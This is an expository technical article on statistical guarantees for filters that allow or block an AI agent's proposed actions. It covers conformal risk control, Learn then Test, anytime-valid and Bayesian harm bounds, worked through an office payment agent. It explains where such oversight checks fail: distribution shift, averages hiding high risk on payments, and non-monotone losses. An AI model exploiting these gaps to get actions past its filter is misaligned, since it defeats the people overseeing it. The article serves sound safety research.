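# Distribution-free and Bayesian certificates for AI action filters

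## What an action filter is and what a certificate for it can promise

An action filter is a program that allows or blocks each action an AI agent proposes, before the agent executes it. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that can take actions such as sending messages, editing files, booking travel and paying bills. Developers use filters because agents misread instructions, and a stranger can sometimes steer one with a cleverly worded email. Anyone can test a filter and count how often harmful actions get past it. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee, derived from assumptions that hold, that this will happen no more often than an agreed limit.

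Two traditions in statistics supply these guarantees. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, uses past cases to control how often decisions based on any predictive model's output go wrong. Its guarantees are distribution-free, meaning that they hold whatever probability distribution generated the cases and however poor the model is. Bayesian statistics assigns weights to a set of candidate explanations of the world and revises the weights as data arrive. Both traditions use the word "guarantee", but for statements that would mean quite different things to a person whose money the agent is spending.

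That person could be real. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's Dots, assistants that send emails and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects.

### The office agent and its filter

An office agent that sends email and makes payments for a small company might receive an invoice and propose to pay 2,400 euros to the account number printed on it. The filter receives the proposal and its context (the invoice, the payee's history, the user's instructions) and computes a score from 0 to 1 for how risky the action looks. The score can come from a trained classifier, a second language model or a few hand-written rules. The guarantees of conformal prediction hold regardless of the score's quality, but the filter is less useful if the score is poor.

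The filter allows an action if its score is at most a threshold, written $\lambda$. If the payment scores 0.35, the filter allows it when $\lambda$ is 0.4 but stops it when $\lambda$ is 0.3. Raising $\lambda$ therefore lets more actions through.

Many systems can also ask a person. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Subscribers in the United States can approve purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026). The mathematics is simplest if an action sent to a person counts as blocked. The certificate then covers only the actions the filter allows without asking a person, so it doesn't cover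 an employee's mistaken approval of a fraudulent invoice.

A filter that blocks every action never lets harm through, so it satisfies any upper limit on harm. A certificate is therefore useful only if its threshold still lets the agent do most of its work. Several of the results below imply that this is impossible under certain conditions.

### The log, the loss and the budget

The company keeps a log of 500 past proposals, of which 450 are emails and 50 are payments. For each one, a reviewer has recorded whether executing it was, or would have been, harmful. If nobody used these cases to train the score, they can serve as a calibration set, a set of $n$ labelled past cases that a method uses to choose the threshold. The calibration cases must be kept out of training because a score looks better on the cases used to train it than on new ones.

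The loss of a case is 1 if the action is both executed and harmful, and 0 otherwise. A harmful email with a score of 0.6 has loss 0 at every threshold below 0.6 and loss 1 at 0.6 and above. A harmless email has loss 0 at every threshold, even when the filter wrongly blocks it. As the threshold $\lambda$ rises, the loss of a case can go from 0 to 1 but never back, and the proofs for conformal filters rely on this. Other losses are possible, such as the number of euros a company loses. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, illustrate their method with a classifier of MRI scans where the worst mistake, on a stroke, has loss 100 and the mildest has loss 0.1.

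The average loss over the actions the agent will propose is the risk at that threshold:

$$R(\lambda) = P(\text{score} \le \lambda \ \text{and the action is harmful}).$$

The risk budget $\alpha$ is the highest average loss the company accepts. If $\alpha$ is 1%, the company accepts, on average, one harmful executed action per hundred proposals. The hundred includes proposals the filter blocks, so if it blocks half of them, one in fifty executed actions is harmful, or 2%.

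A method can use the log to draw conclusions about the next action only if there is some link between the two. Conformal methods rely on exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines cases as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. For the office agent, this means that the 500 logged actions and the next one were equally likely to come in any order. If no two scores are equal, the new action's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 501.

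Independent draws from one distribution (i.i.d. draws) are exchangeable, but exchangeable cases can depend on one another. If a company shuffles an archive of past actions, labels 500 and sets aside one more for testing, those 501 are exchangeable by construction, even though drawing without replacement makes them dependent. Nothing guarantees that an action proposed tomorrow will be exchangeable with the logged ones. The company may have changed suppliers since the log ended, or it may have compiled the log in a quiet August and switched the filter on in December.

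A certificate is different from observed compliance, which is a rate measured in tests. If the filter let through three harmful actions among last quarter's 500 proposals, the 0.6% rate describes only that quarter. A theorem can turn such a record into a limit on future harm, but only if its assumptions hold in the future; otherwise, the company has only the observed rate.

Bayesian methods make the link through theories. A theory here is one complete probabilistic account of how observations and harm arise. Suppose a company considers two theories about payments to payees it has never paid before. Under the mild theory, 2% of such payments are harmful, independently of one another. Under the grim theory, 20% are. Before looking at the log, the company gives the mild theory a weight of 90% and the grim theory 10%. These weights are the prior. The log contains ten payments to new payees, one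 of them harmful. The probability of that record is $0.02 \times 0.98^9 \approx 0.0167$ under the mild theory and $0.2 \times 0.8^9 \approx 0.0268$ under the grim theory. Multiplying each prior weight by the matching probability, then rescaling so that the weights add up to 1, gives the posterior, which is about 85% for the mild theory and 15% for the grim one. The weights shift only slightly, and ten payments are a short record.

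### Four promises under one word

The weakest-sounding promise is an average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, prove for their method that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big] \le \alpha,$$

where $\hat\lambda$ is the threshold the method computes from the calibration set and $L_{n+1}$ is the loss of one new case. Both the 500 logged cases and the new case are random here, and the expectation runs over all 501 of them. The score, the budget, the size of the log and the unknown distribution stay fixed. One way to picture it is a very large number of companies with the same kind of agent. Each collects its own log of 500, sets its own threshold and then submits a single new action. At most 1% of those new actions are both executed and harmful. The assumption is exchangeability.

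A company sets its threshold from a single log and uses it for more than one action. We can work out how far that threshold's true risk can stray from 1% using a theorem in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues. They state the theorem for conformal prediction with i.i.d. data, but it also applies to the filter if we replace prediction errors with executed harmful actions. With 500 cases and a 1% budget, the true risk exceeds 1% for up to about 44% of possible logs.

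The reason is sampling luck. A threshold whose true risk is exactly 1% would let through, on average, five harmful cases in a log of 500. The conformal method allows only four, so it chooses a looser threshold whenever the log contains four or fewer such cases, which has a binomial probability of 44%. The overshoot is usually modest, with about one log in ten leading to a true risk above roughly 1.6%. Still, a manager who reads "at most 1%" as a property of the filter now running in the office has misread the theorem and has about a 44% chance of being wrong about that filter.

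Bates and colleagues offer the statement that this manager probably wanted:

$$P\big(R(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Only the calibration set is random, because the risk $R$ already averages over new actions. The failure probability $\delta$ is the chance of drawing a log that understates the risk so much that the method sets the threshold too high. At $\delta = 10\%$, at least nine logs in ten produce a filter whose true risk is within the budget. The guarantee does not cover a company that draws one of the other logs, and the company cannot tell that it has drawn one.

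The stronger guarantee makes the filter less permissive, by an amount that depends on the inequality used. The simplest version that Bates and colleagues present uses Hoeffding's inequality and requires the loss rate in the log to stay below $\alpha - \sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. For the office agent, this limit is 1% minus 4.8%, which is negative, so no threshold qualifies and the filter blocks everything. The log would need more than 11,500 cases for the limit to be positive. Bates and colleagues show this version only for illustration, and recommend the exact binomial calculation for a loss that is always 0 or 1. For the office agent, that calculation allows a threshold that lets through one harmful case in the log, compared with four under the average guarantee.

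Their proof also assumes that cases are i.i.d., which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. According to the textbook, some stronger condition is necessary because a high-probability statement works only if proportions in the log settle near the true proportions as the log grows, and exchangeability alone does not ensure this.

A long-run guarantee drops the probability distribution altogether. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the level of caution after every outcome, a little stricter after an error and a little looser after a success. Their theorem concerns prediction sets, which are sets of candidate answers that should contain the right one. After $T$ steps, the share of sets that missed the right answer satisfies

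$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1\} + \eta}{T\eta},$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, $\alpha_1$ is the error level at the start and $\eta$ is the step size, the distance the method moves after each outcome. Nothing in this needs to be random. The sequence of cases is fixed, it can be any sequence at all, and the inequality holds for that one sequence. For a company that cares about its own history, and not about a population of imaginary companies, this has obvious appeal.

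The bound is loose until $T$ is large. With the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments and a starting level of 1%, its right-hand side is $199/T$. This permits a gap of about 40 percentage points after 500 steps, and the limit doesn't fall to one point until step 19,900. The bound also covers only the overall rate, so ten harmful payments among a thousand actions count as 1% whether they are spread over a year or all happen in one afternoon. The method also needs the outcome of each case, which may take weeks to learn for a fraudulent payment.

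In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) aim for an upper bound on the probability that a particular action, in a particular context, leads to harm. Unlike the three statements above, such a bound would be about the invoice on the desk. The action and its context are fixed, but whether harm follows is random, with the probability that the true theory assigns to it. The past data are also random, so the bounds hold only with some probability over what the filter has observed. A tighter bound generally holds with lower probability.

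They explain the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. Averaging the members' estimates of harm works well enough when the majority is right, but the correct member may be in the minority. Taking the highest estimate is safe because the correct member's estimate cannot exceed it. For a payment to a new payee, the average of the mild and grim theories, weighted by the posterior, gives a 4.7% chance of harm. The cautious estimate is the higher of the two, the grim theory's 20%. Suppose the filter blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm is above a harm cutoff of 10%. A filter that averages then allows the payment, and a cautious one blocks it.

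Some theories are implausible, so Bengio and colleagues adjust for how plausible each theory is, and the cautious filter considers only theories with enough posterior weight. Their bounds also require the true theory to have had some prior weight. If payments to new payees are harmful half the time, but the company considered only theories that put the rate at 2% or 20%, no amount of data can add the missing theory, and even the cautious estimate of 20% is too low.

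### How a 1% average can hide a 10% rate on payments

Payments make up a tenth of the office agent's proposals. Suppose that at the chosen threshold 10% of all proposed payments are executed and harmful, while no email does any harm. Then

$$R = 0.1 \times 10\% + 0.9 \times 0\% = 1\%.$$

The budget holds exactly, and one payment in ten goes to the wrong account. The log would contain five bad payments out of 50 and no errors in 450 emails.

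The high-probability and long-run guarantees do not solve this problem. The first makes the bound more reliable, but the bound is still on the same average $R$. The second counts errors over a sequence, where harmless emails lower the error rate just as they do in a population. Such cases are common, because most of an office agent's actions are routine and the harm a company fears most comes from a few kinds of action. An average over all actions will therefore nearly always understate the error rate on the dangerous ones.

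*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in a clinic. A doctor gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, and the ranges are right for 95% of patients. The ranges could still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right often enough for everyone older. Statisticians call the 95% figure marginal coverage. A patient would want conditional coverage, a 95% chance of being right given that patient's own age, history and symptoms. For the office agent, the equivalent would be a filter under which each proposal, given everything in its context, has at most a 1% chance of being both allowed and harmful.

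### Why distribution-free methods cannot protect every single input

No distribution-free method can give a guarantee that holds at every individual input and still be useful. Barber and colleagues trace this result to earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman, who showed that prediction intervals with such a guarantee must have infinite expected length at almost every input, provided that no single input has positive probability. A filter that blocks nearly everything is the counterpart of an infinitely long interval. The short proof in Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook is easy to adapt to filters.

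A calibration method that kept the 1% limit at every input, whatever the distribution of cases, would have to block any given proposal almost every time. For example, the proposal might be the 2,400-euro payment with this exact invoice attached. Imagine an altered distribution, identical to the one the company actually faces except that one case in a million is this exact payment and it is always fraudulent. Under the altered distribution, the method can meet its limit only by blocking the payment at least 99% of the time. But a log of 500 cases from that distribution contains the payment with a probability of at most 500 in a million, or 0.05%. Any other log could just as well have come from the actual distribution, and a method that computes its threshold from the log will do the same thing in both cases. It must therefore block the payment at least 98.95% of the time under the actual distribution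 too.

If the poisoned case is made one in a billion, then rarer still, the figure rises to 99%. Since the choice of payment was arbitrary, the same figure applies to every input. A filter that ignores the log and allows each action at random with probability 1% would do no worse.

Under the theorem, a method that is valid for all distributions has to block at this rate under every distribution in which inputs do not repeat, even if the data are well-behaved. This is because nothing in the log can rule out a spike of harm at a point that the log does not contain.

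The same comparison gives a similar limit for most emails and invoices, even though they are strings of characters and so, strictly speaking, each has some positive probability. If the exact payment occurs with probability $p$ in the ordinary world, and the second world differs only in that this payment is always fraudulent, then the filter can allow it with a probability of at most $1\% + 500p$. This is 1.05% for a proposal that turns up once in a million. The only exceptions are inputs that recur often enough to appear in the log many times, such as a fixed monthly rent payment.

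Barber and colleagues examined a weaker guarantee, which protects every group of actions above a certain size rather than every action. Suppose the harm rate must be at most 1% within any group that makes up at least a tenth of all proposals, however the group is defined. An easy way to achieve this is to run the filter with an overall limit of 0.1%, because a group that large with a harm rate above 1% would by itself push the overall rate above 0.1%. Their main theorem, which concerns the length of prediction intervals, shows that no distribution-free method does essentially better than this crude tightening of the limit.

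The office agent's log of 500 cases is too small for the crude tightening. Conformal risk control in effect adds one imaginary harmful case to the log, so with 500 cases the filter cannot allow anything if the budget is below 1 in 501, about 0.2%. A budget of 0.1% requires at least 999 cases.

Restricting the groups to sensible ones, such as "proposals similar to this one", helps only when the definition of similarity is simple. Barber and colleagues measure complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the permitted groups can pick out every possible subset. If it is small relative to the number of cases, a modified conformal method gives useful intervals. If it reaches about twice the number of cases, a slightly stronger version of the guarantee, which must hold for all exchangeable data, is again no better than the crude tightening. Suppose a developer represents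 each proposal as a list of $d$ numbers and defines "similar" as lying within some distance of a central point. With 500 cases, the negative result applies once $d$ reaches 1,001, and many of the numerical representations that language models produce are longer than that.

Naming a few groups in advance does work. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in the textbook that a conformal method calibrated separately within each group keeps its guarantee within each group, under exchangeability alone. The company can therefore set one threshold for payments and another for emails. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) covers a version of this for language models' tool calls, with risk control stratified by role. Each group's threshold has to be set from that group's cases alone. Fifty logged payments cannot support a limit below 1 in 51, so a 1% limit on payments would stop every payment, and a 2% limit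 would require a threshold below the score of every harmful payment in the log. The choice of groups also matters, because a limit on payments as a whole can hide a bad rate on payments to new payees, just as the overall average hid the bad rate on payments.

The Bayesian bound can cover the single payment because it is not distribution-free. The two-worlds argument applies to any method that must also be right in the poisoned world. A Bayesian filter may give that world so little prior weight that it never enters the plausible set, and the filter can then allow the payment. If the company had instead given substantial weight to the theory that this exact payment is fraudulent, a log without the payment in it would barely change that weight, and the cautious filter would block the payment. If the company did the same for every payment, the filter would block them all, much as the theorem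 requires of distribution-free methods. The protection of an individual payment therefore depends on which such theories the company decides deserve weight, and it has to decide before the log can provide any evidence about them.

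## Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control sets a filter's threshold by counting how many harmful actions in the log each candidate threshold would have let through. It uses the largest threshold $\lambda$ that satisfies

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $L_i(\lambda)$ is the loss of logged case $i$ at that threshold. The extra 1 stands for the next action. Nobody knows its loss yet, so the rule counts it as the worst possible. If no threshold satisfies the inequality, the filter blocks everything. Angelopoulos and colleagues, who introduced the method, define $\lambda$ the other way round, with larger values more cautious, so in their paper the rule takes the smallest $\lambda$.

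### Setting the threshold from the office log

With 500 logged cases, the rule permits a threshold if the number of harmful actions it lets through, plus one, is at most $501\alpha$. At a 2% budget this limit is 10.02, so the threshold may let through up to nine harmful actions. At a 1% budget the limit is 5.01, so up to four are allowed.

Suppose 25 of the 500 logged actions were harmful, and the ten lowest scores among those 25 are 0.31, 0.38, 0.44, 0.47, 0.52, 0.55, 0.58, 0.61, 0.63 and 0.66. Under a 2% budget, the threshold must stay below the tenth score, 0.66. It can't equal 0.66, because an action that scores exactly $\lambda$ goes through. Since there is no largest number below 0.66, the company needs to fix a grid of candidate thresholds in advance. On a grid of hundredths, the rule picks 0.65. Under a 1% budget, the threshold must stay below the fifth score, 0.52, so the rule picks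 0.51.

The harmless cases affect the result only by adding to $n$. If the log had nine or fewer harmful cases, every threshold would pass at 2% and the filter would allow everything, which is reasonable because an agent that does so little harm stays within the budget without a filter.

The extra 1 is also why the office agent cannot have a budget below 1/501. A threshold that lets through no harmful case still leaves $1/(n+1)$ on the left-hand side, no matter how good the score is, and even if no logged action was harmful.

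No other deterministic rule that ignores the order of the log can get below this floor. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) gives an exact test for whether such a rule keeps the average guarantee. The test holds out each of 501 cases in turn, sets the threshold from the other 500, and adds up the losses of the held-out cases. The rule is valid for all exchangeable data if and only if this total never exceeds $501\alpha$ for any 501 cases. When $\alpha$ is below 1/501, the total must be less than 1. If each loss is 0 or 1, the total must then be 0, so the rule can never allow an action that could turn out to be harmful. A filter can get below the floor by blocking half of its decisions at random, which halves its average loss but also halves the work the agent gets done.

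### Why the guarantee holds

The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues compares the company's threshold $\hat\lambda$ with one the company could set if it already knew how the next action would turn out. Call this second threshold $\lambda^*$. It is the largest threshold at which the average loss over all 501 cases, including the new one, is within the budget:

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} L_i(\lambda^*) \le \alpha.$$

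Such a threshold always exists, because a filter that blocks everything has a loss of 0 on every case.

The company's threshold is never higher than $\lambda^*$. The rule counts the new loss as 1, and the actual loss is 0 or 1, so any threshold that passes the rule's test also passes the test with the actual loss. This step requires the loss to have a maximum. If the company counted euros instead of harmful actions, it would have to name a maximum loss $B$ and add $B$ in place of 1. A high maximum, such as 50,000 euros, would make the test harder to pass.

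The threshold $\lambda^*$ depends on the 501 cases but not on their order. If the cases are exchangeable, then given the unordered collection, each is equally likely to be the new one. The expected loss of the new case at $\lambda^*$ is therefore the average loss of all 501 at $\lambda^*$, which is at most $\alpha$ by definition. The argument fails if the new action is not exchangeable with the log.

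The last step uses monotonicity. Since $\hat\lambda \le \lambda^*$, the filter in use is at least as strict as the one with the extra knowledge, and a stricter filter cannot raise the loss of any case. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)] \le \mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\lambda^*)] \le \alpha.$$

We can also count directly for the office agent. Under a 2% budget, the new action is both executed and harmful exactly when it is one of the ten lowest-scoring harmful actions among the 501. If no scores tie and there are always at least ten harmful actions, the probability of this is 10/501, or 1.996%, so the rule uses almost the whole budget, apart from rounding to the grid.

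Losses that can take values between 0 and 1 can leave more of the budget unused. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the unused part is at most $2/(n+1)$ for i.i.d. cases whose losses do not all jump at the same thresholds. Bai and Ramdas recover some of it by computing the unused budget for every possible new case and sharing it out. In an image-classification test with 50 calibration cases and a 15% budget, their method raised the average loss from 14.21% to 14.95% and made the predictions more specific. The office agent leaves almost none of its budget unused, so it has little to gain from this method.

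In experiments, the average loss is close to the chosen limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with a 10% limit on the average share of polyp pixels it misses. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, with 1,000 calibration images each, the mean loss was 9.87% and the standard deviation 1.14 percentage points. In a second task, with 30,000 calibration images and a 5% limit, the mean was 4.99% and the standard deviation 0.11 points. Random splitting makes the cases exchangeable, so these experiments check the theorem where its main assumption holds, but don't test how often it holds in practice.

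### What a poor score costs

No step of the proof mentions what the score measures, so the guarantee holds even for a score that is pure noise.

Suppose again that 5% of proposals are harmful and the budget is 2%. If the score is a random number, harmful and harmless actions are equally likely to fall below any threshold. The filter can let through about two in five harmful actions, so it also lets through only about two in five harmless ones and blocks most of the agent's work. If the score instead ranks every harmful action above every harmless one, the filter allows all the harmless actions. It also allows harmful ones until it uses up the budget, because the rule takes the largest threshold that passes. The company can choose a lower threshold, since monotonicity preserves the guarantee for anything stricter.

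In the worst case, the score is reversed and gives harmful actions the lowest values. The filter then executes about 2% of proposals, nearly all of them harmful. The certificate still holds because the budget limits harmful executions per proposal. A company that saw this result would probably ask for a limit on the share of executed actions that are harmful.

### Losses that fall as the filter loosens

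The theorem does not cover a limit on the harmful share of executed actions. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) treats the same target for a classifier that may decline to answer. For the filter, the loss is $\alpha$ for a blocked action, 0 for a harmless executed one and 1 for a harmful executed one. The average of this loss is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the harmful share of executed actions is at most $\alpha$. But when the threshold rises past the score of a harmless action, that action's loss drops from $\alpha$ to 0. A stricter filter can therefore have a higher loss, so the last step of the proof fails. A loss that includes late fees on wrongly blocked bills can also be higher for a stricter filter.

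The failure can be as bad as the loss allows. In a counterexample from 2022, Angelopoulos and colleagues make the loss at each threshold an independent coin toss, except that blocking everything is always safe. Suppose there are 100 thresholds, each with a true risk of 3%, and the budget is 2%. In a log of 500, any one threshold has a 6.7% chance of showing nine losses or fewer. The chance that at least one of the hundred does so is 99.9%, and the rule will choose a lucky one. Its average loss is then almost exactly 3%. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, write the general result as

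$$\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)] = p\,\big(1 - (1-q)^m\big),$$

where $p$ is the true risk at each of the $m$ risky thresholds and $q$ is the chance that one of them looks safe in the log. As $m$ grows, the average loss approaches $p$, and $p$ can be 99%. Monotone losses rule this out because they tie the thresholds together. A permissive threshold cannot look safe in the log unless every stricter one does too, so adding thresholds does not add chances to be lucky.

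One repair, from the original paper, makes each loss monotone by replacing it with the highest value it takes at the current threshold or any stricter one, then applies the ordinary rule. This restores the guarantee, but the result is useless for the harmful share of executed actions. Every case has a loss of $\alpha$ when the filter blocks it, so the replaced losses are never below $\alpha$. With the imaginary case included, their average always exceeds the budget, so the filter blocks everything.

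Angelopoulos's repair from 2026 replaces monotonicity with stability, meaning that the chosen threshold should not depend much on any single case. Let $\hat\lambda_{-i}$ be the threshold computed without case $i$, and let $\lambda^*$ now be the threshold that some reference method computes from all $n+1$ cases. The method is $\beta$-stable if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} L_i(\hat\lambda_{-i})\Big] \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} L_i(\lambda^*)\Big] + \beta.$$

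By exchangeability, the left-hand side is the expected loss on a new case. If the reference method keeps the average loss at or below $\alpha - \beta$, the expected loss of the method in use is at most $\alpha$. For monotone losses, the ordinary rule has $\beta = 0$, which recovers the 2022 theorem.

The guarantee is then useful only if we can find a small $\beta$. If the loss changes smoothly with the threshold, and the average loss crosses $\alpha$ steeply and only once, the excess shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The filter's loss jumps between 0 and 1, so it does not meet the smoothness condition. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also relies on smoothness and stability to calibrate how far an agent's new policy may depart from a safe one.

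For the harmful share of executed actions, Angelopoulos's bound on the excess is

$$\beta = \frac{2\max\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\}\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1},$$

where $K$ is the largest number of places in the ranking of scores by which the threshold moves when one case is removed. With 500 cases and a 2% limit, each place costs 0.39 percentage points, so an average shift of five places uses up nearly the whole limit. $K$ should be small when the score ranks actions well and large when the harmful share hovers near $\alpha$ over a long stretch of the ranking. A poor score therefore weakens the guarantee itself here, whereas with a monotone loss it only makes the filter less useful. Angelopoulos suggests estimating the average of $K$ by resampling the log. That is practical, but a limit that relies on such an estimate is approximate.

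Aldirawi and colleagues do not use stability. They assume i.i.d. cases, a fixed grid of $m$ thresholds, and a most cautious threshold whose true risk is within the budget. With losses between 0 and 1, they prove that the ordinary rule exceeds the budget by at most

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2m)}{2n}} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\log(2m)}}.$$

A company can subtract $D$ from its budget and run the rule with the remainder. For 500 cases and 100 thresholds, $D$ is about 8%, which exceeds a 2% budget. The log would need almost 8,000 cases to bring $D$ below 2%. Aldirawi and colleagues also show that the excess for this rule can be of order $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$, so a better proof could improve only the constants.

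### Guarantees for the filter in use

Even with a monotone loss, the guarantee holds only on average over logs, so an individual log can lead to a threshold whose true risk exceeds the budget. With logs of 500 cases, this happens for up to 46% of logs at a 2% budget, slightly more than the 44% at a 1% budget. The high-probability method of Bates and colleagues, called risk-controlling prediction sets, limits this share to $\delta$.

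The method computes an upper confidence bound on the true risk at each threshold, starting from the strictest, and stops loosening the filter before the bound exceeds the budget $\alpha$. Testing many thresholds requires no multiple-testing correction, again because of monotonicity. The method can fail only if it accepts the lowest threshold whose true risk exceeds the budget, and the bound at that threshold fails with probability at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 10\%$ and a 2% budget, the exact binomial bound permits five harmful cases in the office log, compared with nine under the average guarantee.

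Learn then Test, a related method from 2021, does not require monotonicity but needs a correction for multiple tests. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*. It tests the hypothesis that each candidate setting violates the limit, and accepts only the settings for which it rejects that hypothesis. The simplest correction divides $\delta$ equally among the candidates. With 100 thresholds and $\delta = 10\%$, each test may wrongly accept a setting with a probability of at most 0.1%, and the filter may then let through at most one harmful case in the office log.

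That is a major drawback if the loss is monotone, but Learn then Test also works for the harmful share of executed actions. With the same 100 thresholds and a 2% limit, a threshold qualifies if it lets through at least 342 logged actions and none of those is harmful. An office agent with a good score could meet this condition. Learn then Test looks like the most practical of these options for a company that wants this kind of limit and has only 500 cases.

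Jawad and colleagues apply the method to a filter that produces no score. The filter is a language model that follows a written instruction and answers "block" or "allow", so they can adjust only the instruction. They generate a pool of instructions from training data, keep those whose missed-attack rate they can certify as within the target on separate data, and choose the one that allows the most harmless traffic. On four datasets, covering attacks such as prompt injection and attempts to extract sensitive information, the chosen instructions kept the missed-attack rate within the target in held-out tests.

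The miss rate here is the share of attacks that are missed, so harmless cases do not help to certify it. To certify a 2% miss rate with $\delta = 10\%$, a single instruction must be tested on at least 114 attacks and miss none. With 20 candidate instructions, the minimum rises to 263. The office log has 25 harmful cases, far too few for either test.

Developers are also tempted to rewrite an instruction after seeing how it did on the calibration data and then test the new version on the same data, which invalidates the ordinary correction. A second procedure by Jawad and colleagues allows this but reveals only limited information about the protected data after each test. It stops when it has used up its error allowance.

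### Guarantees that survive repeated recalibration

A company that keeps labelling actions will want to update its threshold. The methods above make their promise for one log of a fixed size, and each update is a new opportunity to draw an unlucky log. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, aim for a guarantee that covers all the updates together:

$$P\big(R(\hat\lambda_n) \le \alpha \ \text{for every } n\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

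where $\hat\lambda_n$ is the threshold after $n$ labelled cases. They assume i.i.d. cases and a monotone loss, and they permit a threshold if its loss rate in the log is at most $\alpha - \gamma_n$. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a budget of at most one half, the safety margin is

$$\gamma_n = 1.44\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}\Big(2\log\big(\log_2(n/m^*) + 1\big) + \log\frac{\pi^2}{6\delta}\Big)}.$$

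Here $m^*$ is the smallest number of logged cases for which the margin fits within the budget. For a 2% budget and $\delta = 10\%$, $m^*$ is 285, and the filter blocks everything until the log has that many cases.

The proof uses Ville's inequality, a result about gambling. If a gambler starts with one euro, never goes into debt and plays only fair or unfavourable games, the chance that their wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$ euros is at most $\delta$. Hultberg and colleagues build a process that behaves like this gambler's wealth and would grow large if the log's loss rate ever fell too far below the true risk. Because the inequality covers the whole history of the game, the company can check the log as often as it likes.

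The slowly growing term $\log(\log_2(n/m^*)+1)$ is needed because the guarantee covers every update. Hultberg and colleagues prove that it is unavoidable for methods of this form. If a fixed schedule of margins shrinks faster than $\sqrt{\log\log n / n}$, the true risk is certain, under mild conditions, to exceed the budget at some point.

The table shows the tradeoff each guarantee requires for a 2% budget and $\delta = 10\%$. The average true risk is the true risk of the resulting filters, averaged over many logs, assuming that scores do not tie and harmful cases are plentiful.

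| Guarantee | Harmful cases permitted, $n = 500$ | Average true risk | Harmful cases permitted, $n = 5{,}000$ | Average true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (conformal risk control) | 9 | 2.0% | 99 | 2.0% |
| High probability, exact binomial bound | 5 | 1.2% | 86 | 1.7% |
| Learn then Test, 100 thresholds | 1 | 0.4% | 70 | 1.4% |
| Anytime-valid (Hultberg and colleagues) | 0 | 0.2% | 64 | 1.3% |

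With 500 cases, the anytime-valid filter uses only a tenth of the budget, and with 5,000 it uses about two thirds. A company that knows it will not deploy before it has 500 cases can tune the margin to that size in advance, and the filter may then let through two harmful cases instead of none. Hultberg and colleagues compare their margin with John Duchi's simple formula for a log of fixed size. Duchi's formula, like Hoeffding's inequality, is too loose for the office log. Its margin at 500 cases is above 2%, so the filter would block everything.

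These guarantees concern a threshold's true risk, which is an average over future actions. A hospital or a company may care about what its own system has done so far. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) considers a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of the answers its medical assistant releases to fail an automatic check. Withheld answers don't count toward the limit, and the cases are not exchangeable because the hospital keeps retraining the model.

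The method runs a separate bet for each threshold on a grid. The bet's wealth rises when an answer that the threshold would release passes the check, falls when such an answer fails, and stays the same when the threshold would hold the answer back. If the threshold is unsafe, the bet is fair or unfavourable, so by Ville's inequality its wealth is unlikely ever to become large. The method certifies a threshold once the wealth of its bet passes a preset level, and the system uses the highest certified threshold.

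The resulting theorem bounds the failure rate among released answers by $\alpha$ plus a term that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of answers released so far, so the bound is loose at the beginning. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, the bound holds at every moment of one system's history. Instead of exchangeability, the theorem assumes that the model and score change only between rounds, that the failure rate does not fall as the threshold rises, and that any drift in the failure rate stays within known limits. Someone also has to check the answers, and the guarantee covers only the failures that this check detects.

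With the 15 thresholds that Khosravi and Huo use, a 2% limit and $\delta = 10\%$, a threshold needs at least 543 passes to be certified, even if there are no failures and the method always places its largest permitted bet.

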